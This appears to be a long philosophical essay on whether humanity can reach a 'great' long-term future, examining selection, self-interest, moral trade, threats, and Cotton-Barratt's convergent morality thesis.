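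A person who is unsure which view is right might average them. If every view's best feasible future counts equally, and the person gives one-third credence to a linear view and two-thirds to bounded ones, common-sense utopia scores about 0.53 in Moorhouse and MacAskill's example. But they point out that this method has an absurd consequence. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the affectable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone using this method would have had to cut the linear view's weight in ordinary choices to less than a billionth of what it was, just because its best case had become so much better. Moorhouse and MacAskill think more plausible methods give linear views more weight, at least in choices between options that are all better than extinction.

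MacAskill made a similar point in reply to Shulman, who had argued that the most valuable worlds to protect are those in which things systematically go right. MacAskill agreed about worlds where people come to hold the best moral views, but not about worlds where success is easy only because the maximum possible value is low. Reaching 100% of the possible value on one moral view may matter much less than reaching 100% on another.

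Other readers have questioned how rare great futures are. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the product model, which scores each factor between 0 and 1, leaves out futures with negative value, such as one in which humanity spreads suffering wildlife across the universe. It adds that efforts to make humanity more powerful could then do harm. This objection doesn't show that great futures are any more common. A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* thought the questions about resources were less difficult than MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest. In the commenter's view, minds like ours probably mean by "best" a universe filled with computers that simulate minds, each in its own fantasy world. That may be right, but someone would have to choose this over every other use of the universe, and the commenter admitted that whoever was in charge might prefer chaos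 and suffering.

Even if an easygoing view is right, a society has to do a lot to become a common-sense utopia, including ending war and nearly all animal suffering, and no present society comes close. But it would have fewer decisions to get right. If a great future depends on five decisions, a process that gets each one right 80% of the time will reach it in about a third of cases, compared with about 1% if it depends on twenty. The claim that great futures need an excellent process would therefore be much weaker if an easygoing view is right, because a fairly ordinary process would often be good enough.

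### Selection

Flight evolved more than once, although only a tiny fraction of possible genomes code for working wings. Selection can produce such a rare outcome without foresight, as long as the traits it favors happen to lead there. For selection to produce a good long-term future in the same way, good values would have to help the people who hold them survive and spread.

Patience is the best candidate for such a route. Most people care less about benefits further in the future, so they spend money they could have invested. People who want to help others regardless of when they live have a reason to save more, and perhaps to have more children. Forethought calls the resulting advantage asymmetric growth. If such people started with 1% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grew 2% a year faster than everyone else's, they would own half of all wealth after about 230 years and 99% after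 about 460, without persuading or coercing anyone.

But patience makes people richer whatever their goals, which may be to cover planets with shrines to themselves or to spread a misguided ideology. Forethought also points out that people may make the big decisions too soon for compound growth to matter, and that it might be right to discount the future, in which case patient people would be the ones making a mistake.

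Competition can also push a civilisation in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls this an evolutionary future. Farming is the main historical example. Farmers could get more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Yet early farmers had worse diets and more disease. Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

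According to Assadi, three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future:

- A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but make the world worse.
- Separate powers could agree to hold back. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing by dividing their waters into numbered spots, drawing lots for them and moving along by one spot each day. They policed the system themselves.
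- Defence could become so much easier than attack that a group could ignore its rivals. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands were in this position before farmers had ships that could reach them.

It is difficult to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future if all three conditions fail. If it couldn't, the probability of such a future, given that humanity survives, is at least the probability that all three fail. Assadi doesn't put numbers on them, but someone who gives each condition an even chance of holding, supposing the others have failed, should accept at least a one-in-eight chance of an evolutionary future. To bring that minimum below 1%, they would have to give each condition a chance of nearly 80%.

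Such confidence is hard to justify. No state has ever ruled the whole world, and one that did might later break up. Agreements between rivals are fragile because each side has to trust the other to keep its word. For instance, two countries might agree that one of them has a 60% chance of winning a war, and avoid fighting by giving that country 60% of the disputed resources. The stronger country can then use its share to demand more.

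Many modern practices survive despite being uncompetitive. Assadi suggests that many countries' strict limits on nuclear power are an example. But selection may not have had time to remove such practices, because technology keeps changing which ones are advantageous. If technology eventually stops changing, selection could remove them.

An evolutionary future could be good. Competition did a lot to produce today's world, which contains many good things. But how well something spreads is different from how good it is, so anyone who expects this route to lead to a great future needs a reason to think the two closely match.

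The post *What the Moral Truth might be makes no difference* gives a reason to expect a mismatch between true moral views and the values that will control the future. If Denmark wants to do what is truly best, while France only wants to occupy as much of space as possible, Denmark must use some of its resources to keep its settlements pursuing the right aims. France has an advantage because it can put everything into expansion and weapons. The post argues that there is no reason to think true moral views are among those that spread best.

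In the comments, Wei Dai suggested that a civilisation might not be able to become truly powerful unless it is good at philosophy and willing to act on its conclusions. He argued that philosophy gave the West logic and science, which helped it dominate the world. If skill at philosophy also uncovers moral truths, selection might favour people who know them. Another commenter replied that the West's rise involved genocide and colonisation, and that science helped by making the West more powerful, not more moral. The post's author took Dai's point seriously, but still expected powerful groups with simple aims such as expansion to win.

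Someone else doubted that selection would have such a large effect. Settlers at the frontier may face strong pressure to expand quickly, but most people will eventually live far behind it, where long-term survival and efficient use of materials may matter more. And if the first settlers' values hardly change, there will be little variation to select from. These objections make it less likely that competition will ruin the future, but they give no reason to expect competition to favour the right answers on population ethics, digital beings and everything else that matters.

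Assadi mentions one way for uncompetitive values to survive. A group could compete as hard as anyone until it was safe from its rivals, and only then pursue what it cared about. The expansion of the universe might provide that safety, because in tens of billions of years it will cut groups of galaxies off from each other. But a group that could follow this plan for that long and still keep its values would already have a very reliable decision process.

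### Self-interest

Perhaps a civilisation could reach a great future if everyone worked out what was best for themselves and pursued it. Forethought compares this to a ship's crew who don't care about reaching an island but will get paid only if they do their jobs. Adam Smith observed that people owe their dinner to the self-interest of the butcher and the baker, not to their kindness. Humanity also became much richer over the last few centuries, although hardly anyone was trying to make the whole world rich.

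A good future could come about without a reliable process if two philosophical views are both true. One is that the best future is the one with the most total wellbeing. The other is that goodness is a property of conscious experiences that people can detect directly, so someone who has a truly good experience tends to recognise it as good. People looking for the best life for themselves would then keep discovering the same wonderful experiences, and might fill the world with them. Forethought sees some merit in both views but thinks nobody should be confident in either.

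The analogy with wealth fails when the people who would benefit don't exist yet. A trade usually makes both parties richer, so self-interest leads people to trade, and the world's wealth goes up. But suppose a rich society of a billion people can use a galaxy either to make its members' lives slightly better or to create a trillion new people with wonderful lives. If total wellbeing is what matters, creating the new people is far better, but no current member gains from it, and the possible people can't offer to pay for their own existence. Self-interest may also make things worse, for example if people create digital servants who do useful work but have bad lives. And it gives nobody a reason to protect things whose value is separate from any benefit to anyone, which may include nature and beauty.

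The best experiences may be out of reach for everyone alive. A bat couldn't understand human life without ceasing to be a bat, and in the same way, humans might have to become something else to have the best experiences. If so, people could only create those experiences for other beings, and self-interest gives them no reason to do that. People may also refuse what is best for them. If pleasure is all that matters in a life, the best thing for someone might be to become a machine for producing pleasure, and many people wouldn't want that.

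A related hope is that people will produce valuable things as a means to other ends. Almost any large project requires knowledge and engineering, which may be good in themselves. But someone who buys books to become well read will own far fewer than someone who wants as many books as possible. On a fussy moral view, a gap that large is enough to lose most of the value.

People might also run out of selfish things to buy. Someone with a fortune millions of times larger than any today might then give nearly all of it away, even if their wish to do good was weak. The evidence so far doesn't support this. Forethought puts billionaires' total wealth at around $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Some selfish wishes also have no limit. A person might want ever more blissful copies of himself, or a larger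 collection of galaxies than his rival has. Very rich people will probably spend most of their wealth on wishes that are hard to satisfy, and only some of those wishes will be moral.

### Moral trade

Moral trade is an exchange between parties with different moral views that each party considers an improvement. Suppose Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about preventing litter. If Bob starts to recycle and Annie stops dropping litter, both will think the world is better. A person who cares intensely about something that others hardly value can get a lot of it this way. Forethought compares this to a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He controls only a small fraction of the world's wealth, but he can get most of the coins because most of their owners would rather have his money.

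The gains could be very large if people settle other galaxies. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, while a small minority are total utilitarians who want as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority. The majority would get nearly everything it wanted, and the utilitarians would lose only about one part in 20 billion. If the galaxies were instead divided in proportion to each group's numbers, a utilitarian minority of 1% would get only 1% of what it wanted, and the majority would own billions of galaxies it had little use for.

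The utilitarians would have to offer something in return, and they could, because people differ in where and when they want resources. Someone who wants to live near Earth, or to have more goods soon, could give up distant galaxies in exchange for nearby or earlier resources from someone who doesn't care about location or timing.

Moorhouse and MacAskill, who also wrote Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, think trade is the most likely way to reach a mostly-great future if the target is narrow. They doubt that most powerful people will come to the right moral view and act on it. Trade might need only a minority who do, perhaps as few as one person in a million, provided they can bargain with everyone else.

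Groups can also gain from compromise when they want the same resources. Suppose one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom. If they split the resources equally and each uses its share separately, each gets half of what it wanted. But they might instead pool the resources to create beings who are both very blissful and very wise. If each group considers these beings 90% as good as the ones it would have created alone, both get 90% of what they wanted. Forethought calls such compromises hybrid goods.

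Trade helps much less when both groups hold linear views. In the Milky Way example, the utilitarians do so well because the majority is easy to satisfy. Two groups that each want as much of every galaxy as possible have nothing they can give up without losing much of what they value. A hybrid good could still help, but if the groups start with equal shares, each would have to consider it more than half as good as its own favourite use of the resources. That is unlikely if the best uses are very specific and much better than everything else. Without a hybrid, a group that owns 10% of the resources gets about 10% of what it wanted.

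Groups with similar interests may find it harder to trade. If Annie and Bob both care about worship but believe in different gods, they can't worship both gods at once. Either of them would probably gain more from trading with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment.

If the correct moral view is linear and has linear rivals, the result depends on how much its supporters own before they start trading. Forethought roughly guesses that altruists are about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand is an altruist, altruists make up only 1% of people with linear preferences, and not all of them will have the correct view.

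*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* argues that moral trade matters only if some people, but not all, have correct moral views and considerable power, and that this may be unlikely. The objection is overstated where the correct view is easy to satisfy, because a small group can then trade for what it needs. It is much more convincing where linear views compete with each other.

This is a problem for Cotton-Barratt, who expected trade to make mixed worlds uncommon, meaning worlds where only some groups use their resources well. He also expected value to scale roughly linearly with resources, but a view like that gains least from trade when rival views are linear too. If several groups with linear views share the universe, and the only one with the right values has 30% of the resources, the future may achieve about 30% of its possible value. He gives such outcomes very little probability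 in his sketch.

Bargaining also makes threats possible. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he refuses, she may do it, and if he gives in, he has fewer resources for what he values. Either outcome is worse by his standards than a world without Alice.

Even a few threats could destroy most of the value of the future. Suppose that, on some linear view, carrying out threats does ten times as much harm per unit of resources as the best use does good. If 5% of resources go to carrying out threats and the rest to the best use, the future is worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, which is just short of mostly great. At 10%, it is worth less than extinction. People with the correct moral view may also be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even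 if nobody carries out a threat.

Forethought's essay considers what would happen on different moral views if some people came to hold the correct one and could trade.

| Correct moral view | If a small share of resources goes to carrying out threats | If nobody carries out threats |
|---|---|---|
| Low ceiling, joint counting, bads not much weightier than goods | Mostly-great future likely | Likely |
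| Low ceiling, joint counting, bads much weightier | Unlikely | More hopeful |
| Low ceiling, separate counting | Unlikely | More hopeful |
| Linear, bads not much weightier | Uncertain, and unlikely unless the view combines well with its rivals | Still unlikely |
| Linear, bads much weightier | Unlikely | Still unlikely |

Preventing threats would therefore help on several views, but it may be hard. Forethought's essay suggests that superintelligent AI could make contracts unbreakable, which would help people who want to trade but don't trust each other. The essay expresses less confidence that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably stopped threats, or that such a system would last, and it says that it doesn't study the problem in depth.

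Assadi gives a reason to doubt that contracts will become so trustworthy. In 2015, entrants in a programming contest competed to write nuclear weapons inspection software that looked honest but secretly helped one side cheat. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real weapon, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Rivals who build a system together to enforce an agreement would have to rule out tricks like this.

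### Is trade an exception to step 3?

In a moral trade, no single party has to decide well about the whole future. In the Milky Way example, the majority gives up the other galaxies in exchange for something it wants more, without ever working out how those galaxies should be used. This looks like a counterexample to step 3, because the world reaches a great future even though no one person or institution gets most of the important decisions right.

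But a decision process can be a mixture of people, institutions and practices, so the fair test is whether the whole arrangement is reliable. Forethought stresses that different ways of making collective decisions can lead to very different results. Under majority rule, the majority could ban something it values little but a minority values highly. If people vote mainly to show loyalty to their group, good arguments may have little effect. And if only a few people have power, it is less likely that any of them will hold the correct view.

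The timing of a bargain also matters. People who mostly want a comfortable life would settle for little in a bargain struck today, but once they are very rich and have all the comfort they want, they may ask for much more. The outcome also depends on what would happen if the parties failed to agree, because the side with less to lose can hold out for better terms.

Two worlds could have the same people, with the same wealth and moral views, and differ only in how their collective process works. One protects minorities, enforces contracts and prevents extortion. The other lets the majority ban whatever it likes and does nothing about threats. The first world could reach a great future through trade, while the second probably couldn't. When trade goes well because of the collective process, it is therefore a reliable process made up of many parties, so step 3 still holds.

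A world can still reach a great future through trade by luck. Bargaining helps people get what they want, which is different from helping them find out what is good. If all the parties are badly wrong about what is good, even perfect trade may leave them with a future worth very little. Someone has to hold the correct view, and if the world did nothing to make that likely, it is lucky to have such a person. To be reliable, a trading process would also have to preserve many moral views, give people the chance to improve them, and protect small groups until they can bargain.

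If trade counts as a reliable process, Cotton-Barratt's argument doesn't always need step 4, the claim that reliable processes reach much the same moral conclusions. People who trade only need to agree on the terms. So someone who doesn't expect careful thinkers to agree about morality could still work towards a world where people bargain well, as long as some of those thinkers get morality right.

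This works best if either the correct view or most of its rivals are easy to satisfy. If many powerful groups hold competing linear views and can't find good hybrids, supporters of the correct view would need about half of all resources to make the future mostly great. They would get that much only if they were very lucky, they took it by force, or a large share of the other powerful people came to agree with them.

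## The convergent morality thesis

Supporters of the correct moral view would have less need to bargain if careful reflection led other people to the same view. In *moral realism*, posted the same day as *Beyond Maxipok*, Cotton-Barratt argues that it may well do so, and that the agreement could extend beyond human beings. The full title has a tilde, meaning "roughly", before "realism". The EA Forum's *Draft Amnesty Week (2024)* lists the post among the unpolished drafts published there in March 2024, and Cotton-Barratt had written most of it about two years earlier.

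### What the thesis claims

The convergent morality thesis is that "for some non-tiny fraction of possible minds, their extrapolated volitions will (approximately) coincide", and will also coincide with what we would end up thinking was good. Cotton-Barratt gives it a probability of about 75%, up from 60% in his earlier draft, and says the figure doesn't feel robust.

The thesis is that many possible minds would end up wanting much the same things if they reflected well, and that humans are among those minds. If a tenth of all possible minds would come to value mathematical elegance above everything else, but humans wouldn't, their agreement would not help anyone hoping for a future that is good by human standards.

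The claim about us also assumes that "we" would end up agreeing with each other. If two thoughtful people would reach incompatible conclusions, at most one can belong to the group that agrees. So the thesis includes a smaller convergence claim about humans, or at least about humans who try hard to work out what is right.

There are infinitely many possible minds, so a "fraction" of them means nothing until someone decides how to weight them, which Cotton-Barratt doesn't do. One could give more weight to minds with simpler designs or to minds that the universe produces more often, and the thesis might be true on one weighting and false on the other.

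For the thesis to support step 4, "approximately" also has to mean that minds agree closely about how much different futures are worth. Agreement on most questions doesn't guarantee this. On the product model of value, one person's ideal future might score 1 on five of six factors by another person's standards, but 0.03 on the sixth. The two people agree about nearly everything, yet each one's ideal future could be worth only 3% of the maximum to the other.

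The thesis is about which moral views minds would reach if they reflected well. It could be true even if most people with power never act on the right moral view.

### Yudkowsky's earlier version

A precursor of the idea is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 as the aim for a very advanced AI. The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed, and would do little if they rarely agreed. Yudkowsky called it "spread" when the result of extrapolation is unpredictable, so that the same person might end up wanting any of several things.

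Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to work out what people would want if they "had grown up farther together". People who grow up together influence each other, so this condition makes them more likely to agree. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence for convergence, since the same people might have reached different conclusions if they had reflected separately.

Someone also has to decide what counts as reflecting well. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* denies that all human values lead to one end point on reflection, and suggests studying how large the "fingerprints" of an AI's creators would be if they set the standards for what counts as a human value. The thesis faces a similar difficulty, because a group that sets the standards of good reflection for everyone can produce agreement by writing its own values into them. Agreement among minds that each reflect by their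 own standards would be much stronger evidence for the thesis, but it is harder to get.

### Why the thesis doesn't need moral realism

Cotton-Barratt calls the thesis something like an empirical analogue of moral realism, because it is a prediction about what minds would want, not a claim about moral truth.

*Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* gives examples of people who agree about whether human values would converge but disagree about moral realism. A follower of Kant who rejects moral realism and a realist who thinks moral facts are part of the natural world could both expect all humans to reach the same ideals after a certain kind of reflection. A follower of Hume who rejects realism and a realist who thinks moral facts lie outside the natural world could both expect human values to be too different to converge.

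Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of posts on moral anti-realism, connects the two questions more closely. In a comment on *moral realism*, he wrote that he had looked for versions of realism that would affect what altruists should do and had found only two. The first relies on irreducible normativity, the idea that some facts about what people ought to do can't be explained in any other terms, and Gloor thinks this concept doesn't work. In the second, the true morality is whatever people who want to do the most good would converge on under ideal conditions for reflection. He thinks this is almost certainly false in its strongest form, though he expects some convergence.

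Gloor and Cotton-Barratt therefore disagree mainly about how much agreement to expect. Cotton-Barratt says many of the intuitions that used to draw him to realism now draw him to the convergent morality thesis. But these intuitions may not support both views equally well. A strong feeling that cruelty is really wrong may be a reason to believe in moral truth, but it is a weaker reason to predict that an intelligent alien would agree.

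### Three observations about human reflection

Most of Cotton-Barratt's evidence comes from how human moral reflection seems to go. He observes that people can predictably make moral progress by thinking, reaching new answers along with arguments that would have persuaded their earlier selves.

A commenter replied that this shows only that humans share some moral assumptions and methods for making progress, which may not be enough for convergence. For example, two people might both start by believing that suffering is bad and that their views should be consistent. Both might come to oppose factory farming for reasons that would have persuaded them when they were younger. They could still disagree about whether it is good to create a trillion extra happy people, because nothing they share settles that question.

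Cotton-Barratt also notices that he is more likely to move towards the views of smart people who have thought long and hard about a topic than they are to move towards his. The effect is stronger the smarter they are, the longer they have thought, and the more of his considerations they already know. This resembles how people treat experts in subjects where there is something to find out.

The same commenter suggested that conformity could explain the overlap. If so, Cotton-Barratt shouldn't expect to agree with societies he has had no contact with. His evidence about distant cultures is weak here because it comes mostly from past philosophers, and he admits that their societies had a lot in common with his own. Those philosophers also helped shape how people think about morality now, so agreement with them may be partly inherited. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* stresses that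 anyone who appeals to moral convergence needs a genuine history of how it came about. Two societies reaching the same view without any contact would be better evidence than many societies copying one another.

Cotton-Barratt's remaining observation is that, if he imagines handing people the keys to the universe, he cares less about their current moral views than about whether they would make a serious effort to work out the right thing to do and then do it. But he is probably imagining people who already share many of his assumptions. He presumably wouldn't give the keys to the thoughtful paperclipper he mentions in *Beyond Maxipok*, however hard it tried to work out what was right. His preference may also be a result of believing the thesis rather than separate evidence for it, since someone who expects reflection to make people's moral views converge will care more about effort than about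 starting views.

Cotton-Barratt says that his intuitions are stronger for moral reasoning than for judgements of beauty, and stronger for people from similar cultures than for people from very distant ones. He is less sure of them than of similar intuitions about mathematics, where he better understands why people come to agree. He still takes them as a large step away from the view that what people want is "pretty arbitrary".

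A calculation with made-up numbers suggests that Cotton-Barratt is right about this, but that the observations don't support a much stronger conclusion. Suppose someone starts out equally confident in full convergence, in partial agreement based on shared assumptions and methods, and in arbitrary values. Suppose also that the pattern he describes is certain under full convergence, 80% likely under partial agreement and 10% likely if values are arbitrary. By Bayes' rule, the probability of arbitrary values falls from 33% to 5%. Full convergence rises to 53% and partial agreement to 42%, so the evidence only slightly favours full convergence over partial agreement.

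Another commenter supported Cotton-Barratt by pointing out that wings evolved more than once and that octopuses evolved eyes much like those of vertebrates. But wings look alike because they all have to work in air, so the analogy holds only if different minds also face a common problem that has similar moral solutions. Cotton-Barratt proposes "social logic", presumably the demands of living and cooperating with others. That would explain why many minds agree about how to live together, but not about what to do with the galaxies.

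### Paperclips and staples

Cotton-Barratt uses a thought experiment to show how minds could agree on the rules of social life and nothing else. One society values paperclips "deep in their bones", and another values staples just as deeply. Both would probably work out that they should ban stealing. Each might also develop a somewhat utilitarian attitude to resources, sending them wherever they would do most for its members' shared goal. These rules help a society run well whatever it is trying to produce.

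Each society can derive its moral rules from the need to achieve its goals, but it cannot derive the goals themselves. For example, the paperclip makers would never adopt the goal of making staples just by reflecting on how to run a society.

Two moralities can therefore share nearly all their rules and still disagree about almost everything of value. If the staple makers filled the universe with staples, the paperclip makers would consider the result worthless, however honest and efficient the staple makers had been. Forethought argues that present moral agreement among humans is largely instrumental, meaning that people agree on things that are useful for many different purposes. If so, that agreement is mostly about the derivable part.

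*Science-informed normativity* suggests that different values could become similar once people understand the world in new terms, because the values referred to different aspects of the same thing. For example, paperclips and staples both hold sheets of paper together, so the two societies could agree if they realised that this was what they had cared about all along. The thought experiment rules this out by assuming that each society values its object for its own sake. It is much less clear whether humans value pleasure, wisdom and freedom in this way.

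Cotton-Barratt thinks a lot of human morality developed because it helped make more humans, by allowing societies to prosper, feed more people and win wars. He thinks humans, unlike the paperclip makers, have moved beyond this original goal, and the facts seem to support him. People who campaign for better treatment of hens, for example, aren't trying to increase the human population. In his view, the original goal is scaffolding that people have often given up already and will eventually give up entirely.

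But humans could give up one underivable goal and keep others, or acquire new ones. The interest in hens may come from a tendency to sympathise with anything that seems to suffer, and other intelligent species may lack this tendency.

### What the probabilities mean

Cotton-Barratt suggests that making more humans was only scaffolding. If so, he thinks reflection could lead to one of three places, and he gives each a rough probability.

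| Where reflection leads | Probability |
|---|---|
| Each human ends up with significantly different values, and the apparent agreement disappears at higher levels of sophistication | 40% |
| Many humans agree because of peculiarities of humanity, with no reason to expect other minds to agree | 15% |
| Humans agree with some alien minds, perhaps mainly those whose moral intuitions also evolved in a social setting | 45% |

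He thinks agreement among humans alone is the least likely outcome because it requires a more complicated explanation. If individuals diverge, or if agreement extends beyond humans, a single pattern applies to all minds. If only humans agree, something must be special about how close human minds are to each other compared with other minds.

Cotton-Barratt considers it relatively implausible that reflection stops producing agreement somewhere between humans and aliens, but he gives little argument for this, and 15% looks low. Such a limit doesn't seem so hard to believe, since humans share genes, a kind of brain, a childhood dependent on adults and much of their culture. If minds become less likely to agree the more they differ, most humans could easily agree with each other while very few aliens agree with them. Cotton-Barratt's intuitions are weaker for distant cultures, which is some evidence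 of agreement declining gradually.

It is also hard to see how these figures fit with his 75% for the thesis as a whole. Agreement among humans alone probably covers too small a share of possible minds to count. If so, the thesis has a 45% chance of being true when the scaffolding claim is right. Let q be the probability that the scaffolding claim is right, and x the probability of the thesis if it is wrong. Then

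0.45q + x(1 − q) = 0.75.

Even if x is 1, q is at most about 45%. But Cotton-Barratt seems to think the scaffolding claim is more likely right than wrong. And x should be low, because if humans still ultimately want more humans, and aliens want more of their own kind, they are in much the same position as the paperclip and staple makers.

Cotton-Barratt doesn't reconcile the numbers. Part of the gap might come from a second route to agreement, trade between distant minds, which he counts towards the thesis but discusses separately from the three outcomes. To close the gap, this route would have to work in about 55% of the cases where humans and aliens don't otherwise agree, assuming the scaffolding claim is certainly right. He calls the route a realistic possibility but says he doesn't understand the mechanisms well enough to be confident.

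Or he may not really be counting individual divergence. Without it, wider agreement makes up 45 of the remaining 60 percentage points, or exactly 75%. This may be a coincidence, but he wrote in the comments that "in some sense I don't really believe in world A", his label for individual divergence, which is odd to say about an outcome with a 40% chance. He also argues that people should give this outcome less weight when making decisions, but that wouldn't make it less likely.

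For step 4 of the main argument, the three separate figures are more useful than the 75%. If humans or their descendants decide the future, agreement among humans may be enough. On Cotton-Barratt's estimates, the chance of such agreement is 60%, which leaves a 40% chance that careful people end up wanting significantly different things.

### Could the good have a short description?

Cotton-Barratt points out that his thesis, if true, would refute the complexity of value thesis, the claim that what humans value has no short description. The standard measure of complexity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. A million zeros are simple because a one-line program can print them, whereas the shortest program that prints the results of a million coin tosses would almost certainly have to more or less list them.

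Suppose one possible mind in a thousand would end up with the same values as us. A program could describe those values without listing them. It would contain instructions for generating possible minds and working out what each would want after reflection, followed by a number that picks out one of the minds that agree with us. That number would take only about ten bits, since ten yes-or-no choices can distinguish 1,024 cases. If one mind in a million agreed with us, it would take about twenty bits. If a fraction f of minds agreed with us, it would take about log₂(1/f) bits.

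Cotton-Barratt suggests that the idea of "evolved social intelligence", together with the skill of moral reflection, might be a good enough pointer. He accepts that either could turn out to be complex, but his intuition is that both are pretty simple.

Even if what is good has a short description, finding out what it is might take a massive amount of computation. Similarly, the rules of chess fit on a page and determine the result if both sides play perfectly, but nobody has worked out that result.

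The weak point is the instructions for reflection, because if reflecting well requires a long list of standards that only humans would accept, the complexity has moved from the values to the instructions. Yudkowsky, a leading defender of the complexity of value, had already proposed a pointer of this general kind. His coherent extrapolated volition is a way of finding out what people value rather than a list of values. But it starts with the minds of living humans, which contain a great deal of information. If Cotton-Barratt is right, one could start with any of a much wider range of minds and get roughly the same result.

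Moral convergence would matter to anyone who wanted to build an AI with good values. In *AI strategy given the need for good reflection*, Cotton-Barratt suggests that developers might aim to align AI systems with the good by getting them to a point from which they will reflect well. Gloor commented that people often overstate how much convergence there will be. He thinks that whether there is enough to justify such a strategy depends on a tricky weighing of risks and benefits.

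### Agreement through distant trade

The second route to agreement is acausal trade, in which parties who can't communicate or affect each other still cooperate because each can reason about what the other will do. A related idea is evidential cooperation in large worlds. According to *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), humans could benefit by cooperating with similar agents who have different values and live in parts of the universe we can never reach, because one agent's cooperation is evidence that similar agents will cooperate too.

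For example, suppose two people who think almost exactly alike sit in separate rooms, and each can pay $1 to give the other $3. Neither can affect what the other does, so each might decide to keep the dollar. But because they think so alike, each can expect the other to make the same choice, and so can expect to gain $2 by paying and nothing by keeping the dollar.

Near-identical people rarely face such a choice in real life. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* points out that this matters less if the universe is very large, because it may contain huge numbers of beings who think somewhat like us. Suppose that one person's decision to cooperate raises her estimate of the probability that each of a billion such beings cooperates by just 0.001 percentage points. She should then expect 10,000 more of them to cooperate. Evidential decision theory judges an act by what one would expect to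 happen given that one does it, so under this theory she should take those 10,000 into account. Someone who thinks that only an act's causal effects should matter will disagree.

Under such an arrangement, a paperclip society might make some staples when doing so would sacrifice few paperclips, and expect staple societies elsewhere to make some paperclips. The societies would have to agree on terms without communicating, which is difficult. Treutlein models this as a bargaining problem in which agents are uncertain about each other's values and situations. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden looks for a joint policy that divides the gains fairly and that, judged by each participant's own beliefs, could not be changed to benefit one participant without making another worse off. To find it, he has to estimate how much acausal influence other actors think they have on him and on each other.

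If everyone solved this problem the same way, they might all follow the same policy. In a comment on *acausal normalcy*, a reader says that evidential cooperation implies one optimal compromise morality, and that anyone who departs from it misses some of the gains from trade. The commenter concludes that their own values should have very little influence on what they do, since those values are just one sample from all the values in the universe.

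Although this sounds a lot like convergence, a commenter on *moral realism* objected that it is the opposite, because the parties still want different things and have made a compromise that benefits all of them. If they had all come to want the same things, they would have nothing to trade.

Cotton-Barratt agreed that trade between people who already understand their own values isn't convergence. But he thought that what people learn about a wider community of minds might inform their own reflection and change what they want. He wasn't sure there is a clear line between convergence and trade.

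In clear cases, we can test whether a society is keeping a bargain or has changed its values. Suppose the paperclip society learns that there are no staple makers anywhere and never will be. It would stop making staples if it had been making them as part of a bargain, but carry on if it had come to value them. The convergent morality thesis is about what minds would want, so a bargain that changes only what they do doesn't make it true. Forethought likewise treats convergence and compromise as two separate ways to reach a great future.

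Cotton-Barratt mentions a further difference. If minds agree simply because reflection leads them all to the same conclusion, people can discover that conclusion but can't change it. In a bargain, people here might have a small influence on what everyone ends up aiming for, because their values are part of what the bargain has to satisfy. This gives the commenter's objection more force.

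## Whether ideal reflection has one endpoint

Cotton-Barratt's evidence for convergence comes mostly from people's experience of moral thinking. Philosophers have also debated more abstractly whether two people who had all the facts and reasoned without mistakes would end up wanting the same things, wherever they had started. *Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?*, an online essay, defines a moral endpoint as a position that leaves no room for further progress by its own standards. If only one endpoint exists, careful thinkers will converge on it, but if there are many, two people could both do everything right and reach very different ones.

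Facts and consistency rule out many positions, but they can leave more than one. The essay's example for facts is the Chinese government's advice to Cuba to adopt market reforms. If markets are the best solution to a problem, governments that pay attention to results will eventually use them. Its example for consistency is the disagreement between two ancient Confucians, Mencius, who thought people are naturally good, and Xunzi, who thought they are naturally bad. According to the essay, Xunzi's view fits Confucianism better, because rites that draw people away from their natural tendencies make little sense if those tendencies are already good. Someone can consistently think that people are bad and need the rites, or that people are good and should do without them. A person who values perfection above all might settle on the first position, and one who values self-expression might settle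 on the second.

### Smith's argument

The philosopher Michael Smith defended convergence in *The Moral Problem* (1994). On his account, people have a reason to do whatever they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. Fully rational people have no false beliefs, have all the relevant true ones and deliberate correctly. Correct deliberation includes finding means to ends and imagining the options properly, but Smith thought its most important part was trying to fit separate desires into a coherent whole. He claimed that nobody has any reasons unless all fully rational agents would end up with the same desires about what to do in given circumstances. He also thought people could have some confidence that these agents' desires would converge.

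In *Converging on values*, Hubin (1999) points out that anyone could make convergence true by declaring it irrational not to want less suffering. Smith instead described a procedure and predicted where it would lead.

Smith based his prediction on history. Moral arguments tend to bring people into agreement, and some disputes that once looked hopeless have ended. He thought the best explanation was that people were converging on moral truths that are far from obvious. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* calls this the Historical Thesis. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, replies that many of the arguments that produced agreement contained mistakes, or came from people who were persuasive for other reasons. Some were addressed to people in no position to object, and others to people who already shared the speaker's moral education. Sobel thinks Smith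 needs cases in which very different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic, and that he hasn't supplied them.

### Tastes, ideals and starting points

Smith's claim is compatible with some rational people preferring chocolate ice cream and others vanilla. A taste can count as part of someone's circumstances, and everyone can agree that people in those circumstances should indulge it. For example, Smith preferred beer to wine, but he agreed that if he had preferred wine, a bar with very good wine would have given him a reason to go there.

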